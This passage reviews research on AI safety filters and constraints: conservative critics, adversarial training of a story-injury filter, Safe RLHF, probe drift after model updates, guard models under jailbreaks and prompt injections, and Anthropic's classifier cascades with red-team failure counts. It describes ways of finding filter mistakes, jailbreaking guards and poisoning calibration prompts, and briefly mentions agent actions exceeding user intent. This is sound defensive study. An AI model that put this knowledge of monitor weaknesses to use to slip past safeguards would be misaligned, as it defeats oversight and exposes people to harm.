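*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias in two standard methods by comparing the critic's cost estimates with the real cost, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The estimates were consistently too low in several environments. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already reported severe underestimation in a third method, which also did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

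The usual remedy is a critic biased towards caution. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the chance of a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. The training raises the risk estimates for actions the agent currently favours and lowers them for actions already in its records, so attractive but untried actions look riskier. Before each move, the agent draws an action, and if the critic's risk estimate is above a threshold, it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, the agent still acts, taking the least risky of those it drew.

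In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced catastrophic failures during learning by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It could not have removed them all, because the agent learns what a failure is only by failing. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the chance of failure after each update to the agent. The bound is looser when an update is allowed to change the agent's behaviour more, because the critic learned from the old behaviour.

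Later methods differ mainly in where they add caution. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces the cost estimate with the top of its confidence range, and *Don't Trade Off Safety* does the same using several critics. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates for actions that are unsafe or unlike anything in the data. Gao and colleagues have the agent store unsafe situations it has met and add a cost to any situation that resembles them.

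Noise in a constraint doesn't always lead to a breach. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a planner that samples many routes to a goal, keeps the best and samples again around them. It had to avoid an obstacle and stay inside a boundary. Errors in its measured distance from these limits made it too cautious, possibly because a route has to pass a check at every step, so one false alarm is enough to make a safe route fail. When the distances were exact but the planner's model of its own motion had the speed wrong by 80%, it reached the goal and broke the limits in three of five runs. Five runs in one simple simulation are weak evidence, but they show that the dangerous error can be in the goal-seeking part.

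### Testing the options that the optimiser chooses

A safety margin can cover nearly all random options and still fail on the ones the goal-seeking part chooses. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* with a geometric example, restated here with chemicals. Suppose a tank holds amounts *u* and *v* of two chemicals, each between 0 and 1, and is safe if *u* + *v* is at most 1. A learned rule leaves out *u* and accepts any mixture in which *v* is at most 1, so it understates the danger by exactly *u*. To cover this error for 90% of random mixtures, an engineer would set the margin at 0.9, which tightens the rule to *v* ≤ 0.1.

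Only 0.5% of random mixtures now pass the rule and are unsafe. But an optimiser that maximises the total amount of both chemicals will choose *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.1, a total of 1.1, and the tank will fail every time. If the first chemical were expensive, the optimiser would choose *u* = 0 and the tank would always be safe. The share of breaches among the chosen mixtures can therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the goal. With a wider margin of 99% coverage, the rule becomes *v* ≤ 0.01, but the first optimiser would choose a total of 1.01 and the tank would still fail every time.

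The effect was also large in Thind and colleagues' experiments, which used learned constraints on systems such as water networks and chemical reactors. A margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the optimiser's decisions. Statisticians can sometimes correct such a mismatch by giving more weight to test cases that resemble the ones in use, but that doesn't work here. The optimiser often returns decisions exactly on the edge of what the rule accepts, where random inputs almost never land. In two of the simulated plants, 64% and 70% of the chosen decisions lay on that edge.

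Thind and colleagues address this by running the optimiser on a sample of objectives (different prices or demands, for instance), checking each decision it returns against the true constraint, and setting the margin from those results. When they tested certified margins on new objectives, none exceeded its target rate of violations. At equal cost, their correction had no more violations than the alternatives in 57 of 62 comparisons. The method needs a simulator or an experiment that can check sampled decisions against the true constraint, and it assumes that later objectives come from the same source as the tested ones.

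The number of tests needed also depends on how much freedom the optimiser has. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, worked this out for a designer who chooses *d* numbers to minimise a cost, under a constraint that depends on uncertain conditions such as the weather. The designer draws *N* random conditions, or scenarios, and takes the cheapest design that satisfies all of them. Let *V* be the chance that a new scenario breaks this design. For any tolerance *ε*,

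P(*V* > *ε*) ≤ Σ C(*N*, *i*) *ε*^*i* (1 − *ε*)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1,

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenarios out of *N*.

With one design variable, the right-hand side is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of new scenarios break the design, the designer needs 299 scenarios, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. A design fixed in advance would need to pass the same number of tests without a failure. With ten variables, the designer needs about 1,570 scenarios, and with 100, about 11,700.

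In a problem with *d* design variables, up to *d* of the scenarios determine the optimal design, meaning that removing any one of them would change it. The optimiser fitted the design to those scenarios, so its success on them is little evidence of how it will do on new ones. Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra scenarios. With ten variables, going from 95% to 99.999% confidence raises the requirement from about 1,570 scenarios to 2,942.

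The bound assumes that the scenarios are drawn independently from the same source as the conditions in use, and that the designer can tell exactly whether a design satisfies each one. It also assumes that the problem is *convex*, meaning that if two designs satisfy a scenario, any blend of the two does as well. Training a language model isn't a convex problem, since a blend of two harmless models may not be harmless. A language model also has billions of variables, and the bound gives no guarantee unless there are at least as many scenarios as variables. Nor can a learned classifier check exactly whether a scenario is satisfied, which is the problem that Thind and colleagues address.

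### People searching for a filter's mistakes

The story filter that Ziegler and colleagues built in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how differently a classifier can perform on ordinary text and under a deliberate search. Given a three-sentence excerpt from fan fiction, the filter had to reject any fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury. Its classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

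They began with a classifier trained on 166,210 labelled examples and then improved it through *adversarial training*, in which attackers look for cases the classifier gets wrong and developers train it on them. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased earlier attacks to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors made 4,904 rewrites using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

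The final test used 100,033 new examples, 2,447 of which contained an injury. With its threshold at 0.18%, the fully trained classifier missed two of these and wrongly rejected 24.5% of the harmless examples. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, give or take 0.7 points, so filtering caused no measurable loss of quality.

The first classifier, which had no adversarial training, did just as well on this test. It also missed two injuries and stopped 25.5% of the harmless examples. Two misses are too few to estimate either classifier's miss rate precisely. The benefit of adversarial training appeared only when people searched for mistakes. The table gives the average time that contractors took to find one.

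| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The strict threshold had little downside because the language model could easily propose another sentence. The filter rejected 50–60% of the proposed sentences, so it took roughly two tries to get an accepted one. Such a strict filter would not suit a hospital with only one effective drug for a patient, because there would be no substitute if the filter rejected it.

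A low average error rate gave little protection against a deliberate search for mistakes. The filter missed fewer than one in a thousand injuries in ordinary text, yet a contractor could find a mistake in under an hour without any help. However, the attack tool accepted any sentence that scored below 5%, a far looser threshold than the strict filter's 0.18%, so finding a sentence that would get past the strict filter would probably have taken longer.

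The mistakes also became milder as training went on. In the worst of ten sampled attacks on the first classifier, a character had only one hand remaining. In the worst sampled attack on the last classifier, a character saw her father in the afterlife, which only implied that he was dead. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still found sentences that directly described injuries. People who attack the filters on commercial AI models can search for much longer and share what they find.

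### Training a language model under a constraint

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, people did the searching, and the language model that wrote the stories was not trained to get past the filter. A language model can also be trained to do the searching itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a second scoring model, the cost model, trained on people's judgements of harm. The reward model serves as the goal and the cost model as the constraint.

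Both models learned from the same questions and answers, so their accuracy is an unusually fair comparison of a goal and a constraint. Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times.

| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: which answer is more helpful? | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model: which answer is more harmful? | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
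| Cost model: is this answer harmful? | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The cost model ranked answers slightly less accurately than the reward model in two rounds and slightly more accurately in the other. People also agreed a little less about safety (66.5% of the time) than about helpfulness (69.0%), which could account for the difference. So there is little sign that harm is harder to learn than helpfulness. But at an accuracy of about 85%, a reward model would still steer training in a useful direction, while a filter that had to stop every harmful answer would fail often.

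Dai and colleagues first required every answer to have a cost score of zero or less. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. Under that limit, nine answers scoring −1 can offset one scoring +9. Training maximises the average reward minus *λ* times the average cost. The weight *λ* rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under.

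The method worked well by the standards of the time. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers on a set of test questions, many of them written to provoke harm, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This was probably partly because Dai and colleagues kept updating the constraint. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest language model to find new weaknesses, and in every round they trained new reward and cost models on its current answers. A cost model trained only once would have had to score answers increasingly unlike its training data.

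Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, identify a flaw in how the Safe RLHF cost model is trained. It learns partly by ranking pairs of answers and partly from labels that mark each answer as safe or harmful. With *k* answers to a question there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs but only *k* labels, so for ten answers the 45 comparisons can outweigh the ten labels. A safe answer can then get a harmful score because it was compared with safer ones. They also found that certain words could trigger a high score. One answer told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model rated it unsafe, with a score of 0.80, while their replacement, trained only on the labels, scored it 0.05.

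They also replaced the changing weight *λ* with a fixed one that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. They prove that the average will exceed the limit by at most *ε* if *λ* is at least *R*/*ε*, where *R* is the largest possible reward. For example, if rewards go up to 10, a weight of at least 1,000 guarantees an excess of at most 0.01. In practice, they used a moderate weight without checking it against *R*. The guarantee still covers the average and not each answer. Pandit and colleagues say that enforcing the limit on every answer would make the training brittle.

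Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the constraint when it answers. In one version, the model writes several answers and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus *λ* times cost, where cost measures harm. The value of *λ* is set beforehand on a small sample of questions. This resembles the selection example at the start, except that harm lowers an answer's score, whereas the classifier would have rejected the answer. If *λ* is 2, an answer with a reward of 9 and a cost of 3 scores 3 and beats a harmless answer with a reward of 2. Here too the limit applies to the expected cost, so a very harmful answer can be picked if it looks helpful enough.

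### Keeping away from the filter's uncertain region

Many developers put a separate filter after the language model and also train the model to write answers that the filter will pass. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this training tends to produce answers that barely pass. Near the threshold, a small error can flip the filter's decision, so the filter will stop more harmless answers and miss more harmful ones.

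Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the language model for staying away from the threshold. The reward for an answer is

*u* + |*t* − 0.5|,

where *u* is a helpfulness score from a reward model, *t* is the filter's probability that the answer is unsafe, and 0.5 is the filter's threshold. An answer with a *t* of 0.45 earns a bonus of only 0.05, while one with a *t* of 0.02 earns 0.48. An answer with a *t* of 0.98 also earns 0.48, because the filter will reliably stop it.

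Ball and Haupt trained four language models this way on 7,880 prompts, about half of them *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The model GPT-4.1 then scored the output of the whole system, including the filter. A blocked answer counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

| Language model | Helpfulness, before and after | Harmfulness, before and after |
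|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13, 2.26 | 0.27, 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72, 2.75 | 0.19, 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63, 2.66 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77, 2.71 | 0.14, 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for all four models. Helpfulness fell only for the largest model, and that drop was not statistically significant. When Ball and Haupt left out the helpfulness term *u* and used the bonus alone, the smallest model's helpfulness on ordinary harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A useless answer gets the full bonus if the filter classifies it with high confidence. The three larger models kept their overall helpfulness without the term.

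Boundary Guidance's formula has two weaknesses. The bonus also goes to plainly unsafe answers, so a model trained this way could be more dangerous if run without the filter. And a harmful answer that the filter confidently classifies as safe gets as much reward as a harmless one, so the training does nothing to discourage the model from exploiting the filter's most confident mistakes. The lower harmfulness scores suggest that the models did not learn to do this, at least in a single pass through a few thousand prompts. The main comparison was with the same models before this training, so it doesn't show how much worse a model trained only to pass the filter would have done.

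## Which suffers more when conditions change, the constraint or the goal?

Developers test a classifier in one set of conditions and use it in another. A camera tested in summer has to work in winter light, and users of an AI model find new ways to phrase their requests. Such a distribution shift can raise or lower all of a classifier's scores together, which mostly harms constraints. It can also change which cases score higher than others, which harms both constraints and goals.

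### Ranking and boundary

Choosing the best option requires only a correct ranking, while enforcing a constraint also requires a threshold in the right place. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that when a reward model is used to choose an answer, its scores need to be correct only "up to a monotonic transformation", meaning they can change as long as their order doesn't. A correct order isn't enough for a wind turbine that stops only when a bird scores above 90. If every bird's score drops by 10, the ranking stays the same, but an eagle that scored 95 now scores 85 and the blades keep turning.

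Suppose a filter's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for harmful requests follow the same curve around a mean of 4. With a threshold of 2.33, the filter stops 1% of the harmless requests and about 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the scores change but the threshold stays at 2.33.

| Change in scores | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | AUROC |
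|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% | 0.998 |
| All rise by 1 | 9% | 99.6% | 0.998 |
| All fall by 1 | 0.04% | 75% | 0.998 |
| Only harmful ones fall by 1 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |

When all the scores move together, the AUROC stays the same, even though false alarms rise ninefold in one case and misses rise from 5% to 25% in the other. Someone using the scores to pick the 100 most suspicious requests for review would get the same 100 as before.

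The filter catches 75% of harmful requests in both of the last two rows, but a new threshold fully fixes only the first. If every score has fallen by 1, lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores the original error rates. If only the harmful scores have fallen, the same threshold catches 95% of harmful requests again but stops 9% of the harmless ones. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) draws this distinction for software that detects cars with laser sensors. A new threshold can compensate for scores that have shifted, but not for scores that now separate correct detections from wrong ones less well.

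Scores can also drift in this way outside AI safety. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found that credit-risk models kept their ranking ability when the data changed, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Adjusting one constant in each model removed most of the calibration error.

### Replacing the model under a filter

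Some filters for AI models are *probes*, small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt. Probes take little compute to run, but they depend on a model that its developer may replace at any time. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured what happens to an unchanged probe when the model is updated.

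Researchers trained each probe on one version of a model to recognise harmful prompts, and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They tested 16 updates to publicly available models, and tested two of them again with a second set of prompts, for 18 test cases in total. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

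| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base model to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model to chat model | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
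| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(A base model is a language model before its developer trains it to follow instructions. The last row uses a different set of prompts from the others.)

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier is higher than the ratio of those two averages because it is the mean of the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts. The same update caused a larger percentage-point rise on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A probe reading a middle layer of the model flagged 5.3% of them before the update and 48.0% after it.

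The worked example is fairly close to what happened inside these models. In 63 comparisons from the second half of the study, changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores predicted the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for changes in the mean alone.

Most of the failures came from blocking too much. In all ten cases with extra false alarms, the probe also caught more harmful prompts than before, so the change inconvenienced users without reducing their protection. The Mistral chat model is a serious exception, because its probe caught only half as many harmful prompts as before while its AUROC hardly changed.

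Future updates may not err on the side of caution as these did. Eight of the ten overcautious cases came from the first half of the study, where nearly every update turned a base model into a chat model and the probes read prompts without the usual chat formatting. In the second half, Shire and Kim also tried probes that read only the last position in the formatted prompt. None of these stopped too much, and two began letting too much through. All the models were also fairly small, with at most nine billion parameters.

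### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim reset the threshold by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing the value at which the probe flags 1% of them. In the nine cases of the first half, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. They didn't have to label any new prompts or retrain the probe.

The repair restores the false-alarm rate, but not necessarily the recall. After the reset, the Mistral-7B probe in the first row caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts also have to resemble those that users send and be safe from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The ten planted prompts filled the 1% that the probe was supposed to flag, which pushed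 the threshold above every harmless score.

An operator first has to notice that a reset is needed. A check based on the AUROC would have raised no alarm in any of the 18 cases. Comparing the mean and spread of the stored prompts' scores before and after an update worked much better. Across 156 combinations of model and layer in the first half, this comparison flagged 92% of the damaged probes and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones.

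A constraint's sensitivity to an overall shift in scores is therefore a disadvantage, but it is easy to correct where harmless examples are plentiful and someone checks for the shift. A classifier that no longer recognises harm is much harder to correct.

### Attacks from an unfamiliar source

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes on harmful prompts from sources absent from their training data. The study's 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts in total. Some datasets contained ordinary questions and emails, and others contained harmful requests, jailbreaks or *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker hides in material an AI system will read.

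A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, as is usual. When Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

At a fixed threshold, the results varied so much between datasets that an operator could not have predicted the result on a particular dataset from the average. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the prompts in InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It also stopped 0.4% of the questions in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another, which came from the energy company Enron. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent prompts.

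One suspected cause is that the probes learned shortcuts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning that anything resembling an Enron email is harmless. Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. In one version of the probe, 14 of the 50 most influential features lost at least half their weight, or reversed it, when a particular dataset was left out of training.

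But removing those 14 features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features made up for them. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies changed the accuracy on left-out data by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Some of the loss may also come from where the probes' decision boundaries fall. The figure of 0.912 pools scores from a different probe for each left-out dataset. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own prompts well.

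*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly wrapped a harmful request in a business or research setting. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new ones correctly.

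Those accuracies are not directly comparable, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with only 62% of the public ones. A guard that rarely blocks anything would score lower on the new prompts even if they were no harder. The last column of the table estimates how far each model's accuracy would have fallen if only the share of harmful prompts had changed, based on its overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts.

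| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points | Fall from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57 | 3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 46 | 4 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 38 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 28 | 20 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26 | 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 7 | 5 |

The mix of prompts explains nearly all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall in accuracy, since that model caught only 22% of harmful prompts overall, but it explains very little of the fall for the three best models. Qwen3Guard-8B must have caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. Young praises Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for generalising best, but it was right only about half the time on either set, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

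The public prompts may have been in some models' training data, which would make the first column too high. The new prompts may make the second column too low, because Young designed them to get past guards and some of the labels are debatable. In one example, a supposed vendor asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which could be an attack or an ordinary enquiry. Two of the models also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which no threshold could fix. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, sometimes writing the harmful content it was meant to block, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did it in 11.1%.

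### When the ranking fails too

A goal classifier keeps its advantage only as long as it still ranks the options correctly. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several language models seems least likely to answer it harmfully. The router's scores measure harm, but it uses them as a goal classifier would, to choose the best of several options.

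The main data covered 44 language models and 393 requests in seven categories. The harm predictor had an AUROC of 0.856 when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, but 0.651 when they came from categories absent from the training data. For those new categories, the best policy that tuning could find was nearly always to send every request to the same model.

Choosing that one model also became harder with new categories. Bhatti and Vaddina compared the model that looked safest in training with the one that turned out safest on the test requests, which no operator could identify in advance. With familiar categories, the model chosen in training gave harmful answers 0.3 percentage points more often when there were two models to choose from, and 3 points more often when there were 44. With new categories, the differences were 4.5 and 11.3 points.

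These figures depend heavily on how harm is measured. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges rated it harmful. With one of the judges alone, the 11.3 points shrank to 1.2. Copyright requests also account for much of the effect for two models. Still, a change in the requests clearly hurt a system that only had to pick the best option.

Reward models can also lose their ability to rank answers correctly. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compared explicit reward models, which learn to score an answer directly, with implicit ones, which score it by how probable it is under the language model. After training on one set of maths problems, explicit models picked the better of two answers 91.8% of the time on a different set, while implicit ones did so 51.5% of the time, close to chance.

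Reward models also rely on shortcuts. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the questions and reasoning given to reward models, and concluded that their scores depended more on whether an answer's reasoning was consistent than on whether it addressed the question. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) warns that as training changes a language model's answers, a reward model's scores can become miscalibrated or easier to exploit.

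A correct ranking isn't always enough for a goal, either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is the best possible for picking among several finished answers. But a less accurate reward model can give better results when used to train the language model, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If good and bad answers score almost the same, the language model learns slowly.

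A change that raises or lowers all the scores together harms a constraint but barely affects a choice between options, as with Shire and Kim's probes. If the change reorders the scores, it harms both, and it is unclear which it harms more because none of these studies tests a constraint and a goal of equal difficulty under the same change.

### Finding out about errors

People usually notice when a goal has failed, because the photographer has no picture or the new program doesn't run. A constraint's misses can go unnoticed, as when a wind turbine's camera never flags an eagle, and somebody who has got dangerous instructions out of an AI model is unlikely to report it. False alarms are hard to confirm. If a turbine stops for a distant bird that then flies out of view, people can see that it stopped, but nobody can say whether the bird would have hit the blades.

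People notice some of a safeguard's errors, since users complain about unreasonable refusals and some misses make the news. Classifiers that pursue a goal also make errors that nobody notices, such as when a drug-scoring model ranks a good molecule too low for anyone to test. But the misses that nobody notices in a safeguard are the errors it exists to prevent.

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, describe how privacy rules make the problem worse for AI filters. If a company promises its customers that no employee will read their prompts, its operators can see what a filter decided but not whether it was right. This could hide many errors. Across 13 datasets, the three guard models tested in the paper missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and blocked 6% to 10% of harmless ones.

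A second AI model then estimated whether each decision was correct. It was given ten labelled examples from other datasets, the new input and the guard's decision. For the weakest guard, its estimates were correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for simply assuming that every decision was right. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the best version of this method raised accuracy over the same assumption from 68% to 79%, but it helped on only six of the 13 datasets. The second model is also a classifier facing unfamiliar data, so it can fail for the same reasons as the guard.

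Automatic alarms for distribution shift have this weakness too. *KAISEN* (2026) tested alarms meant to warn hospitals when a model that predicts patients' risks starts to deteriorate. No threshold caught every simulated deterioration. In one group of patients, the alarms missed some deteriorations but were almost never false, while in another they missed none but were sometimes false. In a smaller test, the threshold that removed all false alarms also delayed the true ones, so a hospital would have kept using a deteriorating model in the meantime. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to recalibrate the alarm whenever their patients change.

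### Errors that lead to stopping

A classifier may treat unfamiliar conditions as dangerous or as safe. The planner in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* treated them as dangerous. In one version of the experiment, a small neural network judged whether a route came too close to an obstacle or left the permitted area, but it was trained only on the left half of the map, and the goal was on the right. In five runs, the planner broke neither limit, but it never got closer to the goal than 3.3 units, compared with 0.2 for a planner with exact measurements. The planner's violations in other runs came from error in its model of its own speed, not from faulty constraint signals.

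The planning experiment shows that a faulty constraint can fail towards caution, but not that it usually will. Fomin's probes often made the opposite error, classifying more than half of the unfamiliar HarmBench requests as harmless. An unfamiliar animal can also resemble a permitted target, as Tasmanian devils did to Felixers built to recognise cats.

The overly cautious planner stayed safe only because its simulated vehicle could stand still. In another version, the vehicle had momentum and needed a distance of *s*²/(2*A*) to stop, where *s* is its speed and *A* is its maximum braking, set at 1.2. The planner had exact information about the obstacle, which was 1.6 units away. The vehicle avoided the obstacle at a speed of 1.4, when it needed 0.82 units to stop, but ran into it at a speed of 2, when it needed 1.67 units.

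## How reliable are the filters around AI models?

Filters on commercial AI models face nearly all of the difficulties described so far. Few requests are harmful, some users try to get harmful requests past the filter, and the model behind it changes every few months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on its filters since 2025. These filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and, in newer models, with cyberattacks.

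### What a filter reads and when it can interrupt

A filter can check the user's prompt, the model's answer, or both. A prompt filter can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it has to assess the danger without the answer. An answer filter checks the text that could do the harm, and it can stop the model mid-sentence. But some answers look harmless without the prompt.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system with one filter for prompts and another for answers. The company trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making banned chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused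 an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and required 23.7% more computing.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then checks each new batch of text as the model writes, taking into account everything before it. Compared with the old pair, attackers found serious failures less than half as often per attempt, but the new classifier took 50% more computation to run.

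### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a *cascade*, in which a first filter screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a second filter that needs more computation. In the final version, the first filter is a probe that reads numbers Claude already computes internally. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations.

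The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, and a single alarm ends the answer, so a long answer creates many chances for a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word would not trigger it. They also weighted each position in the text in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the averaged score there. Low-scoring positions carry almost no weight, so the probe isn't trained to flag the harmless opening of a harmful answer. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer still carries a large penalty.

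When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score is

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

The team ran this system for a month on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the more expensive stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. The system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

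A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, as Anthropic points out, so the first stage's threshold can be low. If the first stage misses a harmful exchange, the second stage never receives it. The second stage can also clear a harmful exchange that the first stage caught. This happened in Anthropic's tests of a different two-stage filter, which checks the actions of AI agents. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of real actions. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

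OpenAI also uses a cascade, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Its low-compute stage screens for dangerous topics, while Anthropic's screens for attempts to get around the safeguards.

### Failures per attack

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four versions of the system. Attackers had to find one strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a failure as "high-risk" if one strategy got answers to more than five of the eight questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's, as scored on a rubric.

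| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

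The final system's rate of one failure in 198,000 attempts is not a miss rate, because the attempts are not a sample of harmful requests. The attackers made about 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations on one idea. A strategy that worked on only three questions would not count as a failure, even though it produced three harmful answers. Attackers can also reuse a strategy that works. If an attacker fails 10,000 times and then succeeds, the system's failure rate up to that point is 0.1 per thousand, but most of the attacker's later requests may get through.

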